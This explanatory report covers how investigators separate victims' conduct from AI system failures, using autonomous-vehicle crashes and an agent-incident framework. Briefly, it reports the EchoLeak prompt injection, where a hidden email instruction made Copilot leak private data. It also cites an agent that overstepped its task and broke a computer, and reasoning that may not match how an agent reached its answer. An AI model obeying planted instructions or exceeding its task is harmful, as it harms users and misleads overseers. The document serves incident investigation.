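That gives 7.8 m/s, or about 17 mph instead of 39. She would have had a much better chance of surviving.

But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s³. At that rate, the deceleration after *t* seconds is 5*t* m/s², so it takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the car would have reached her before then. After *t* seconds the car has lost 2.5*t*² m/s of speed and covered 19.3*t* − (5/6)*t*³ metres. It would have covered the 22.3 metres to her in just over 1.2 seconds, lost only 3.8 m/s, and hit her at about 35 mph. The car was already slowing gently for a planned right turn, and if the braking had built up from there, the impact speed would have been nearer 31 mph.

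The limit on how quickly braking could build up accounts for most of the difference between impact speeds of 39 mph and 17 mph, though it gets less attention than the one-second suppression. After the crash, Uber raised that limit to 20 m/s³. With the 7 m/s² limit on deceleration unchanged, the new setting would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. Tempe police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 m/s². Braking at that rate immediately would have stopped it in under 21 metres, just short of the pedestrian. All these figures assume that the brakes respond without delay and that she stays where the car hit her, although a slower car would also have given her a fraction of a second more to walk clear.

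The two rules also overlapped, so the but-for test fails when applied to each one separately. If Uber had removed only the one-second suppression, the alert and the gradual slowdown would have come a second earlier, but the software would still not have braked hard, because braking within its limits could not have avoided the crash. If Uber had removed only the rule against braking to soften a crash, hard braking would have started 0.2 seconds before impact and, because it built up slowly, would have cut the car's speed by less than half a mile per hour. Neither change alone would have helped her much, so each rule looks harmless when an investigator tests it alone. The impact would have been clearly slower only if Uber had removed both rules and also raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up.

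### Volvo's brakes and the operator

The standard Volvo's City Safety system could warn the driver of a pedestrian ahead and brake automatically, but it shut off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to Volvo and Uber, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no way to choose between commands from both. Engineers decided to disable City Safety during automated driving long before the trip, so it would have been off regardless of who was in the road.

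The operator's inattention was equally independent of the pedestrian. Video showed her looking down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her last long look down began about 6 seconds before impact, slightly before the radar first detected the pedestrian, and lasted 5 seconds. On an earlier loop of the route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds continuously on the same stretch of road. Nothing suggests that the pedestrian distracted her, or that she would have been watching if the crossing had been lawful.

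Uber trained its operators to look out for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers on test drives. This weakens the objection that operators are less likely to expect people where there is no crosswalk, which could matter for an operator who was watching the road.

### What the reruns changed

Several people worked out what would have happened with one thing altered, and the NTSB reports the results.

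Volvo simulated the crash with City Safety switched on and no response from the driver. It tried 20 variations of the pedestrian's walking speed and angle, because the video left both slightly uncertain. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. In 17 of the variations the car missed her, because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its way, and in the other three it hit her at under 10 mph. These results favor Volvo, which ran the simulation itself and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The impact speeds in the three collisions are also hard to reconcile with the NTSB's description of City Safety, which could reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian. That would have slowed the car from 43 mph to only 15 mph.

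A track test supports the general conclusion without relying on ideal sensors. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard 2017 XC90 at the crash speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

Uber replayed the crash with the software it was using by September 2018. That version correctly labelled the woman as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time to avoid her. This shows that the car's sensors had gathered enough information to recognise her, even though there was no crosswalk. The replay can't show which change allowed the software to avoid her, because the new version included the fixes for jaywalking and tracking history "as well as other changes", according to the NTSB's technical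 report.

To assess the operator, the investigators estimated what an attentive driver could have done. Four days after the crash, a police officer in dark clothing stood with a bicycle at the edge of the road, and a colleague in the test car could see her from 637 feet. But the car in the crash had been coming out of a bend, where drivers tend to look along their own lane, so the NTSB also counted from the start of the straight section, 3.9 seconds before impact. A driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped in time. This estimate looks cautious because it seems to subtract the car's stopping time of 2.1 seconds from the time to impact, although a braking car covers only about half the distance it would have covered at full speed. A calculation based on distance gives the driver closer to 2.6 seconds.

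All of these exercises changed the car or its driver but still had a woman crossing away from a crosswalk. They are good evidence that different software, working emergency brakes or an attentive operator could each have saved her or made the crash less severe. They don't show whether the failures depended on her conduct.

None of them reran the software from the night of the crash with her in a crosswalk. It would have been a fairly simple experiment. The car drove from a detailed stored map that included road markings, so Uber's engineers could have added a crosswalk to the map at that spot and replayed the recorded sensor data through the old software. The result would have settled the disagreement between the two parts of the NTSB's report:

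- If the labels had kept changing and the predicted paths had stayed wrong, her choice of place contributed nothing to the software's failure. The missing goal for jaywalkers was a real weakness, but it was not what failed that night.
- If the label had settled on "pedestrian", location did influence the labelling, and failure dependence was high.
- If the labels had kept changing but the software had predicted a crossing anyway, location mattered to the path and not to the label.

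The recorded images would still have lacked white stripes on the road, so a negative result would not have shown whether the cameras used such stripes. A fuller test would have needed new recordings at a real crosswalk.

Uber's earlier testing suggests that a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk was not enough by itself to produce a collision. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators often met people crossing midblock, yet its list of 37 earlier crashes and incidents includes no pedestrian hit by a test car. This evidence is weak because operators may have taken over in some of those encounters, and nobody reported how often the software had needed them to.

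### San Francisco: the first impact

The second crash involved an empty robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The software recognised the pedestrian correctly for as long as she was on her feet. In one filing, Cruise (2024) published a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, mostly about what the company told regulators, and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

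On the night of 2 October 2023, the robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her into the robotaxi's lane, and its driver later fled. The robotaxi hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did, at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel ran over her. It stopped for about a twentieth of a second, then began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

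Quinn Emanuel wrote that the accident would not have happened but for the Nissan's driver. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, calls this "narrowly true" but not the whole story. The accident also would not have happened but for the woman's decision to cross against the signal. Both claims hold for the first impact and for the dragging, so the but-for test does not distinguish between the robotaxi's two very different failures, and an investigator has to assess each one separately.

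Her crossing contributed to the first impact because it put her where the Nissan could hit her. Whether it contributed to the robotaxi's own failure is less clear. According to Exponent, one contributing factor was that the robotaxi did not anticipate that she might come back into its lane. The software had tracked her accurately across the road and compared both her predicted path and the Nissan's with the robotaxi's route. But it did not check whether she and the Nissan might collide with each other, even though their predicted paths had become consistent with a collision almost two seconds before it happened.

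A blameless pedestrian could have been in the same position after starting on a walk signal and getting stranded when the lights changed. The software would presumably have ignored the coming collision then too, since the gap was in how it handled two other road users. However, Cruise removed much of the description of its prediction software before publication, so an outsider can't tell whether the pedestrian signal was one of the software's inputs.

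Koopman also points to the robotaxi's earlier decision to speed up, from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, while the pedestrian was in the crosswalk in its lane. The software predicted that she would be clear by the time the car arrived, and she was. But Koopman argues that California's rules require drivers to slow down for someone in a crosswalk, and that the car may have broken them. Speeding up would have been at least as troubling if she had been crossing lawfully.

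Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have missed the pedestrian completely if it had called for braking no later than 0.78 seconds before impact, when she had just landed in its lane, 21.5 feet ahead. It sent the command 0.25 seconds before impact. By then the software had lost track of her as a pedestrian and was reacting only to "occupied space" in front of the car. As Koopman says, stopping in time was physically possible, although the car would have had to react the moment she landed.

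In its summary, Exponent is more favorable to Cruise, saying that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That is hard to reconcile with the figure of 0.78 seconds, because the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, which left 2.1 seconds to start braking. Exponent's claim that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the collision is better supported. Drivers typically take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, so only the quickest would have braked in time.

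### San Francisco: the dragging

The second failure began after the robotaxi had stopped. Its software used the last tracking data before contact to determine where on the car the collision had occurred. The woman was lying so close to the front of the car that the car's body hid all but one raised leg from the lidar, and the software classified the impact as a side collision. It was set to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision. The car was already in that lane, but the stored map was wrong about where the lane ended, so the software classified the car's position as unacceptable and the car started moving again.

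The San Francisco failure resulted from the error about the pedestrian's position. Exponent found that the lost label played no part, unlike in Tempe, because the collision software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a vulnerable person.

Her crossing against the signal brought her to the scene but had no other bearing on these failures. The software's mistaken reading of a side impact depended on a body lying low and close to the bumper with one leg raised, and the Nissan had put her in that position. The map error existed before she left the kerb. A cyclist knocked over by a van and lying in the same position would have given the software the same inputs. In the terms of the previous section, outcome dependence on her crossing is complete, and there is no sign of failure dependence.

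The Nissan driver's conduct also matters less in explaining the dragging. The driver threw her in front of the robotaxi, and she would not have been dragged otherwise, but the robotaxi had stopped and could have avoided dragging her by staying where it was. Exponent doubted that a human driver could have avoided the first impact, but had no doubt that an attentive driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. Koopman argues that the software should have needed permission from a remote human operator before moving. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car when it was already pulling over.

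Resistance from her body also caused the car to stop. It made a front wheel spin, the wheel sensors' readings no longer matched, and the software responded to the apparent fault by stopping the car. Otherwise, according to Koopman's reading of the reports, the robotaxi might have continued for up to 100 feet.

Cruise's response shows the risk of treating two failures as one accident. Early news reports blamed the robotaxi for the whole collision and left out the Nissan. Quinn Emanuel found that senior staff became fixated on correcting this and did not point out the dragging in meetings with regulators the next day, though more than 100 employees already knew about it. Staff tried to play a video that showed the dragging, but connection problems disrupted several of the showings. They were right about what started the accident, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles wanted to know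 about the robotaxi's later movement, which it said had increased the risk of further injury, and it suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars.

According to NHTSA, Cruise then recalled the software on 950 vehicles because a car might try to pull over after a collision when it should stay still. The recall's description of the failure doesn't mention how anyone crossed the road. Cruise's example was a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in the car's path, which could happen to someone who had slipped on a wet crosswalk with the signal in their favour.

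## The records and categories an investigation relies on

Investigators could separate the failures in Tempe and San Francisco because the cars had recorded what their software detected and decided from moment to moment. Many AI incidents leave much less detailed records. Each causal question needs its own kind of record, so having plenty of one kind doesn't make up for missing another.

| Question | Record from a vehicle | Record from a chatbot or software agent |
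|---|---|---|
| What did the system receive? | Camera, radar and lidar data, stored map | Full conversation, the developer's standing instructions, files and web pages |
| What did it do with that input? | Labels, predicted paths, planned steering and braking | Written reasoning, replies, calls to tools |
| What did the person do? | Pedal and steering inputs, driver-monitoring data | Messages, permissions granted, actions approved |
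| Which system was it? | Software version and settings | Model version, settings and the code around the model |

Outcome dependence is usually easy to establish. A witness or a traffic camera may be enough to show that a pedestrian would have lived if she had waited. Establishing failure dependence requires the system's inputs, its decisions and the exact version of the software, and the manufacturer often holds all of these. An investigator with few records will therefore tend to learn more about the person's mistake than about the system's.

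### The Katy crash

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 went straight through a junction in Katy, Texas, where it had to turn right, and crashed into a house at more than 70 mph, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police the car was in Full Self-Driving mode, Tesla's name for a partial driving automation system. According to Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026), an arrest affidavit records him saying he was on a delivery run, changed the music on the touch screen and eventually "passed out". He denied having felt ill, and tests found no alcohol or common street drugs.

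Tesla gave a different account four days after the crash. Its head of AI wrote that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and that the pedal stayed down after the impact, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In July, the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), confirmed the override from data recovered from the car, but also described the system as engaged at the time of the crash. So Tesla was right about the override, and the driver may also have been right that self-driving was on.

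The pedal data settle one important point, which is that the software did not choose to drive at 70 mph in a 30 mph street. They leave several others open:

- **Why the pedal went down.** A pedal sensor can't distinguish a deliberate push from a foot that missed the brake or the leg of an unconscious man. Cabin video or medical evidence might.
- **When it went down.** Court documents put the override seconds before the crash, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026). If the car had been doing 30 mph and then accelerated at a brisk half *g*, it would have needed about four seconds to reach 73 mph.
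- **What was steering.** A log of the software's planned path would show whether it meant to turn right at the junction. If it had already planned to go straight on before the driver touched the pedal, that error did not depend on him.
- **Whether the car noticed his condition.** If he did pass out, the driver-monitoring data should show whether the system detected it and what it did next.

Even complete logs wouldn't resolve whether a car should be designed to accept full acceleration towards the end of a residential street. They wouldn't settle the family's lawsuit either, because it accuses Tesla of failing to warn that its self-driving systems were defective.

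The woman was in her own home, so there is no victim conduct to weigh, and the conduct in dispute is the operator's. The Associated Press, in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026), took the pedal data to suggest that the software was not to blame, which goes further than the NTSB did. The NTSB's preliminary report does not say what caused the crash, as Covering Katy News pointed out, and no later finding seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

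The pedal data also have little bearing on other suspected weaknesses in the same software. NHTSA is separately investigating crashes in which, according to the Associated Press, the self-driving feature failed to alert drivers to take over in fog and other poor visibility, but the Katy crash happened in clear daylight.

### Missing data in two Ford crashes

Covering Katy News described the NTSB as having "independently confirmed" Tesla's account. How independent such a confirmation can be depends on who can read the car's data. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) shows how far investigators may have to rely on the manufacturer. It covers two crashes in early 2024, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia, in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles at over 70 mph and killed three people. Both cars were using BlueCruise,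 Ford's partial driving automation, and neither the distracted drivers nor the cars braked.

In San Antonio, the airbag control module stored data from the last five seconds before the crash. The data showed that automatic emergency braking was switched on and that the car never sent a command to activate it. These entries rule out the possibility that the driver had disabled the feature, which a record of only "no braking" would have left open.

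A separate BlueCruise module should have shown why the car didn't respond. It normally stores images from the forward camera and records whether the sensors detected a vehicle ahead, the confidence level of the detection, and whether the system classified that vehicle as moving. It stored nothing about this crash. Ford suggested a sudden loss of power, but police footage showed the car's hazard lights flashing afterwards, and the NTSB never found out why the data was missing. The investigators therefore couldn't tell whether the system had missed the stopped car or had detected it and misclassified its movement, two failures that need different repairs.

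The same module did work in Philadelphia, but it was designed to keep only two seconds of data from before the impact. Another car had swerved around the stopped vehicles moments earlier, and two seconds of data were too little to establish whether that car had blocked the Ford's view of them.

Driver-monitoring data need particular care because they record a judgement by software. In San Antonio, the system rated the driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence, over a five-second period when he looked at the road for about one second. In Philadelphia, the system recorded the driver as looking towards the windshield. When the NTSB's investigators had another driver in a similar car look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel, the system classified his gaze as "Front Windshield". An investigator who relied on the Philadelphia log alone would have concluded that the driver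 was watching the road, when she was probably using her phone.

Ford retrieved and decrypted the data for the NTSB, in one case with a tool that is not sold commercially. The NTSB said that without Ford's help, investigators could not even have established that BlueCruise was on.

No US federal rule requires carmakers to record what partial automation was doing before a crash. The rule on crash recorders covers basics such as speed. In 2024, NHTSA lengthened the required recording from 5 seconds to 20 but added nothing about automation, and in 2025 it dropped a plan to consider doing so. The European Union requires new cars to record the state of their safety and accident-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. The NTSB has asked for US rules since 2017 and now wants NHTSA to require records of whether the automation was available, whether it was engaged, what alerts it gave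 and what faults occurred.

Carmakers can also fail to learn that a crash happened. Ford's cars send the company data wirelessly (*telematics*), but Ford designed its telematics programs to evaluate BlueCruise, and they don't transmit whether the airbags deployed. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash about a month after it happened, when the NTSB contacted the company. The Philadelphia car had automatically called emergency services, but the crash data it sent to Ford did not include whether BlueCruise was active.

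This matters for national statistics, because NHTSA's standing order requires companies to report only the crashes they know about. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes involving partial automation, about 85% of the total. One other carmaker reported 99, another 60, and the rest 35 or fewer each. Tesla learned of 83% of its crashes through telematics, while Ford learned of at most two of its 35 that way.

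Some of the gap may reflect how many cars each company has on the road and how well their systems work. But more than half of new 2023 models from nine other large carmakers could steer and control speed together, so the NTSB thinks crashes involving these systems are probably underreported. A company that searches more thoroughly for crashes will appear more dangerous in this database.

### Records and causes for AI agents

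Software agents have no equivalent of the airbag module. Ezell and colleagues' framework for agent incidents sets out what an investigator would need to recover. It also adds a third group of causes, *cognitive errors*, to the system and contextual factors already described. These are visible flaws in how an agent carries out a task, and the term does not imply that the agent thinks like a person.

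Ezell and colleagues divide these errors into four kinds and illustrate them with a coding assistant that has to add card payments to a website. It might overlook existing code (observation). It might not recognise that a subscription means charging the customer repeatedly (understanding). It might build its own card form when a safer ready-made one is available (decision-making), or leave out error-handling code (action execution).

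They ask for three groups of records:

- **Activity logs** contain everything that went into and came out of the model and the software around it. The user's messages and any outside material help to test contextual factors. The agent's reasoning, replies and actions can help to test all three kinds of cause.
- **System documentation and access** cover how the developer trained the agent, what changed between versions, and the settings needed to run it again. They are the main evidence for system factors.
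- **Tool information** covers what each tool allowed the agent to do, what it returned and which errors occurred.

As with the driver-monitoring log, an investigator can't take an agent's written reasoning at face value. Ezell and colleagues note that the reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer.

The framework has been applied to EchoLeak, a weakness in the AI office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. Security researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data without the user doing anything. Public information was enough to identify the email and weak filtering as causes, but not to determine whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for a request from its user or recognised that it came from someone else and obeyed anyway. An investigator would need Copilot's reasoning and the intermediate prompts to find out.

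Such records may not last. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, which could easily be too short for a harm that comes to light slowly. It kept them for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies, and stored nothing under its agreements with some business customers. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default period that a developer can extend when an investigation begins, and longer storage for riskier uses such as financial decisions.

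The framework has no separate category for victim conduct. It counts a user's vague instruction as a contextual factor, alongside a malicious web page or a tool that stops working. This keeps blame out of the analysis, but it also groups the victim's conduct with an attacker's.

In one case that Ezell and colleagues cite, a user asked an agent to connect to another computer on his network, then walked away and forgot it was running. The agent made changes he hadn't intended and left the computer unusable. His instruction and the access he gave the agent fit under contextual factors, and the agent's decision to go beyond its task is a cognitive error. His absence doesn't clearly fit any category, although he might have stopped the agent if he had stayed.

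It would help if the investigator noted, for each contextual factor, who supplied it and what that person could see at the time. The same-inputs check works here too, because the agent would have received the same input if a colleague had typed the instruction. But the logs may not identify who did what. Ezell and colleagues point out that when an agent uses a web browser, its logs may not show whether the agent or the user accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

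### How databases code the harmed person's conduct

Public databases contain even less information, because the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor take their incidents from news articles. Early coverage can be badly incomplete, as when reporters left the Nissan out of their accounts of the San Francisco crash. An editor who coded the Katy crash in the first days after it happened would have had the driver's claim about self-driving but not the pedal data.

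The AI Incident Database sorts cases by sector of use, kind of risk, type of harm, stage of the system's life cycle and likely technical cause. None of these categories, as Ezell and colleagues list them, covers what the harmed person did. The technical causes can also be too coarse to distinguish different failures. Ezell and colleagues repeat an example in which one automated car failed to handle unexpected braking and another misidentified a stop sign. The database could record both as injury collisions with the same technical cause.

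The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. A person who hurts themselves by misusing a working system could fall under "use", and a person hurt by a faulty system falls under "malfunction", but the definition does not require anyone to record which it was.

NHTSA's order is more precise about which crashes count. According to the NTSB, a carmaker must report a crash if partial automation was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, deployed an airbag, left a vehicle needing a tow, or involved a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. A pedestrian meets the last criterion whether they crossed lawfully or against the signal.

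The 30-second window is valuable because it keeps a crash in the data even when the driver overrides the system just before impact. The Katy crash would count if the override came only seconds before it. If the order covered only crashes in which the software was in full control at impact, it would miss cases where a person took over too late or badly.

Each entry also has a written description, where an analyst can look for the victim's conduct, but it doesn't always agree with the coded fields. The NTSB found a Ford entry that listed telematics as how the company learned of the crash, although according to the description, the driver had reported it.

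### Crashes that other people caused

Analysts sometimes handle victim conduct by excluding crashes that someone else caused. The NTSB's Tempe investigation listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test vehicles, and in 33 of them another vehicle struck the test car. Removing those 33 would leave four and make the cars look almost blameless.

Some of the 33 may have involved a failure by Uber's system. If a car brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there, the driver behind may hit it and take the legal blame for following too closely. The needless braking is still a but-for cause of the crash, and it did not depend on the other driver's mistake. Uber worried that false alarms could make its cars brake violently. The same kind of filter would remove the San Francisco crash, including the dragging, from the statistics because the Nissan's driver struck the pedestrian first.

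Counting all 33 against Uber would be just as misleading, since people also run into ordinary cars. Comparing crash rates can help. Suppose an automated fleet is hit from behind 30 times in ten million miles, and human-driven cars on the same roads at the same hours are hit 15 times over the same distance. Even if all 30 drivers behind were at fault, at least half of those crashes would not have happened to a human-driven car, if conditions match. No single crash report could show this, and the comparison can't show which crashes were the extra ones.

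Filtering out crashes caused by others can also hide a system's strengths. When an automated car slows early for someone running a red light, it prevents a crash that would have been the other driver's fault, but an analyst who uses this filter will give the car no credit. Insurance data can contain a similar filter, because liability claims generally pay out only when the insured party is legally responsible.

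Automated fleets and human drivers are hard to compare fairly. An automated fleet may avoid snow or fast roads, and its operator may report minor collisions that human drivers don't. Tesla's 85% share of reports shows that comparisons between companies can also mislead when the companies find crashes in different ways.

The NTSB cites a comparison that avoids some of these problems. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, compared crash rates for Nissan and BMW models with partial automation to those for the same or similar models with only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking. After allowing for factors such as headlight quality and visibility, it found that partial automation did not lower the crash rate. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so the result may not apply to newer systems. The study also compared cars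 with and without the feature, rather than miles driven with it on and off.

Still, if a system steers well but makes its driver more likely to look away, the crash rate in the study includes both effects. The effect on attention is hard to see in a single crash, because investigators reconstructing it usually take the driver's inattention as given and leave out whatever the system did to encourage it.

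## Which human errors a system should be able to handle

Suppose an investigator finds that a robotaxi travelling at 20 mph hit a pedestrian it would have missed at 10 mph. Its speed was then a but-for cause of the collision. But almost any moving car that hits someone would have avoided them if it had been stopped, so the finding doesn't show that the robotaxi failed. The investigator also needs a standard for how the robotaxi should have handled the pedestrian's mistake.

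### Foreseeable mistakes

Engineering standards usually start from what a manufacturer could have expected. ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use they did not intend but could have predicted from how people behave. Direct misuse triggers the vehicle's dangerous behaviour, as when a driver switches on a motorway feature in a city and it misreads a junction. Indirect misuse makes the harm harder to prevent, as when a driver watches a film instead of the road. This distinction is similar to the one between failure dependence and outcome dependence, but it concerns the people using the vehicle, whereas a pedestrian's mistake is part of the traffic that the vehicle has to cope with.

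Foreseeability alone is too broad a test of which errors a system should handle. Uber trained its operators to look out for jaywalkers, so it had foreseen the kind of crossing that preceded the Tempe crash. But carmakers can also foresee that someone will step out a metre in front of a moving car, and at normal speeds no car can stop in a metre.

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads, therefore adds a second condition. An active system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", where "preventable" means that a careful and competent human driver could have avoided the collision. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) proposes ways to measure both. It uses driving data to decide which scenarios a developer should have foreseen, then simulates them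 to estimate how often a skilled, attentive driver would still crash. It leaves validating its model of that driver to later work.

IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard, lists the assumptions about other road users that a model of safe driving for automated vehicles must include, such as how hard the car in front might brake, but it doesn't set their values. A developer who assumes gentle braking can let its vehicle follow closely, but the car in front will sometimes brake harder than assumed.

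### A formula for keeping a safe distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is an attempt to turn the legal duty to take reasonable care into rules that engineers can check mathematically. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology. They start from five common-sense rules:

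- Don't hit someone from behind.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Don't insist on your right of way.
- Be careful where you can't see far.
- If you can avoid an accident without causing another, do so.

For one car following another, the smallest safe distance is:

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/2b − w²/2B

Here v is the rear car's speed and w is the front car's. The rear car takes t seconds to respond, might accelerate at up to a in that time, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. The front car might brake at up to B. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

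Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s (about 45 mph), the response time is 1 second, the acceleration is 2 m/s², and the braking is 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front one. The rear car covers 20 metres before it responds, plus 1 metre because it may be speeding up. It is then doing 22 m/s and needs another 60.5 metres to stop. The front car needs 25 metres to stop, and the rear car can use that space too:

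20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres

If the gap falls below 56.5 metres, the rear car has one response time to react and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. The RSS term for this is the "proper response". RSS has similar rules for sideways movement, junctions and pedestrians.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that road users never collide if they all follow the rules. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the part about following distance with a theorem prover, a program that checks proofs mechanically. But the guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. If the front car brakes harder than assumed, at 10 m/s², a rear car that kept the required 56.5 metres can still hit it. To allow for a front car that stops dead, the rear car would need 81.5 metres, and traffic would barely flow if every car left that much room. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to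 choose the assumed values, because they determine how much bad driving by others a car has to allow for.

### Responsibility without a counterfactual

Under RSS, a road user who did not make the proper response is responsible for an accident, whether or not it would have happened anyway. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) therefore reads RSS as a set of obligations and permissions under which a car may drive assertively but must not drive aggressively, and society decides where assertive driving becomes aggressive.

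RSS often assigns responsibility differently from the but-for test. In one of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' examples, a pedestrian steps onto a crossing against a red signal when an approaching car is already too close to stop. Under RSS the car is not responsible, although it might well have stopped if it had been going at half the speed. If the pedestrian had stepped out while the car still had room to stop, the car would have had to brake, even with a green light. RSS therefore requires a car to handle a pedestrian's mistake only when the mistake leaves the car enough distance to respond.

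In another example, a car swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle, and the car behind it, which had kept a safe distance, hits the stationary vehicle. The swerving driver had come too close to the stationary vehicle and would count as a cause of the crash under the but-for test. But that driver didn't hit anything, and the one who did had followed the rules, so RSS gives no clear answer about who is responsible.

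The two approaches can also disagree when both parties break a rule. Suppose the rear car from the calculation, which needs 81.5 metres to stop, can't steer away or brake any harder. It follows at 50 metres instead of 56.5, and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, stopping in 20 metres. The rear car then has only 70 metres to stop and hits the front car. Correcting either breach alone would not have prevented the crash, since the rear car would have had 76.5 metres with the proper gap, or 75 with legal braking by the front car. So neither breach passes the but-for test, yet under RSS both drivers are responsible. The RSS answer seems better for an investigator, since the but-for test leaves a crash between two careless drivers without a cause.

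The fifth RSS rule uses a counterfactual, because a car must take evasive action if that would prevent the accident. But this duty begins only once the situation is dangerous and the other party has already broken a rule. Whether the car should have arrived more slowly depends instead on what RSS lets a car assume about places it can't see into.

### Fatal crashes with a different driver

A more direct way to find out what a system should have handled is to put a different driver in the same situation. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) did this in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, placing Waymo's robotaxi software in simulations of real crashes between human road users. They started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017 and kept 72, excluding those with missing records, unsuitable vehicles, unmapped or altered roads, or speed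 limits above 45 mph.

In each crash, the researchers identified an initiator, who made the first unexpected move, and usually a responder, who had to react to it. They stress that these labels do not assign fault. They then replaced one human driver at a time with the software, which drove at the speed it would normally choose. They adjusted the timing so that the two paths would still cross, and the other party never reacted.

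| Role given to the software | Simulations | Crash avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

The perfect score for initiators is less impressive than it looks because many of these human drivers had run red lights, turned across traffic or drifted out of their lane. Software that stops at red lights will avoid crashes that began when a driver ran one. These simulations can't show crashes that only software would start, such as the dragging in San Francisco. Scanlon and colleagues caution that human crashes may not represent the ones an automated fleet would have.

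The responder results are more directly relevant to victims' mistakes. In ten of the 39 simulations, the other party was a pedestrian, and nine of those pedestrians had crossed outside a crosswalk or while traffic had a green light. The software avoided all ten collisions. Each of the nine would probably have lived if they had waited, but a different driver could also have saved them. In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the car from behind, which the car's driver could have done little to prevent.

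All of this compares the software with the people who actually crashed, some of whom were drunk or distracted. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a follow-up by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, uses a stricter benchmark. Waymo released the paper in 2022, and SAE International published it in April 2026. The benchmark is a model called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict", which represents a sober driver who is always looking at the danger. The response time comes from data on real drivers and depends on how quickly a situation becomes surprising. The modeled driver then brakes at up to 8.3 m/s², and swerves if there is room.

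Excluding the three rear-end crashes, there were 36 responder cases. The software avoided 20 of them by ordinary driving, without any urgent manoeuvre. Of the other 16, the software prevented 12 and the model of an attentive human driver prevented 10. The software cut the risk of serious injury by 93% and the human model cut it by 84%. The difference in crashes prevented came entirely from junction cases in which another vehicle turned left across the car's path. Both the software and the human model avoided every collision with a pedestrian or cyclist.

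The software's lead of two crashes in 16 is small, although it also had the lower injury risk wherever either it or the model crashed. The more important limitation is that the model takes over from Waymo's software when the conflict begins, at whatever speed and position the software had chosen. Scanlon and colleagues intended this to isolate reaction and evasive action, and they say that the model leaves out behavior such as taking care around blocked views. In one case, the original driver had been going just under the speed limit, but the model inherited Waymo's speed, which was at the limit. The model didn't slow down in time, and its risk of serious injury came out slightly higher than in the original fatal crash.

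### The child in Santa Monica

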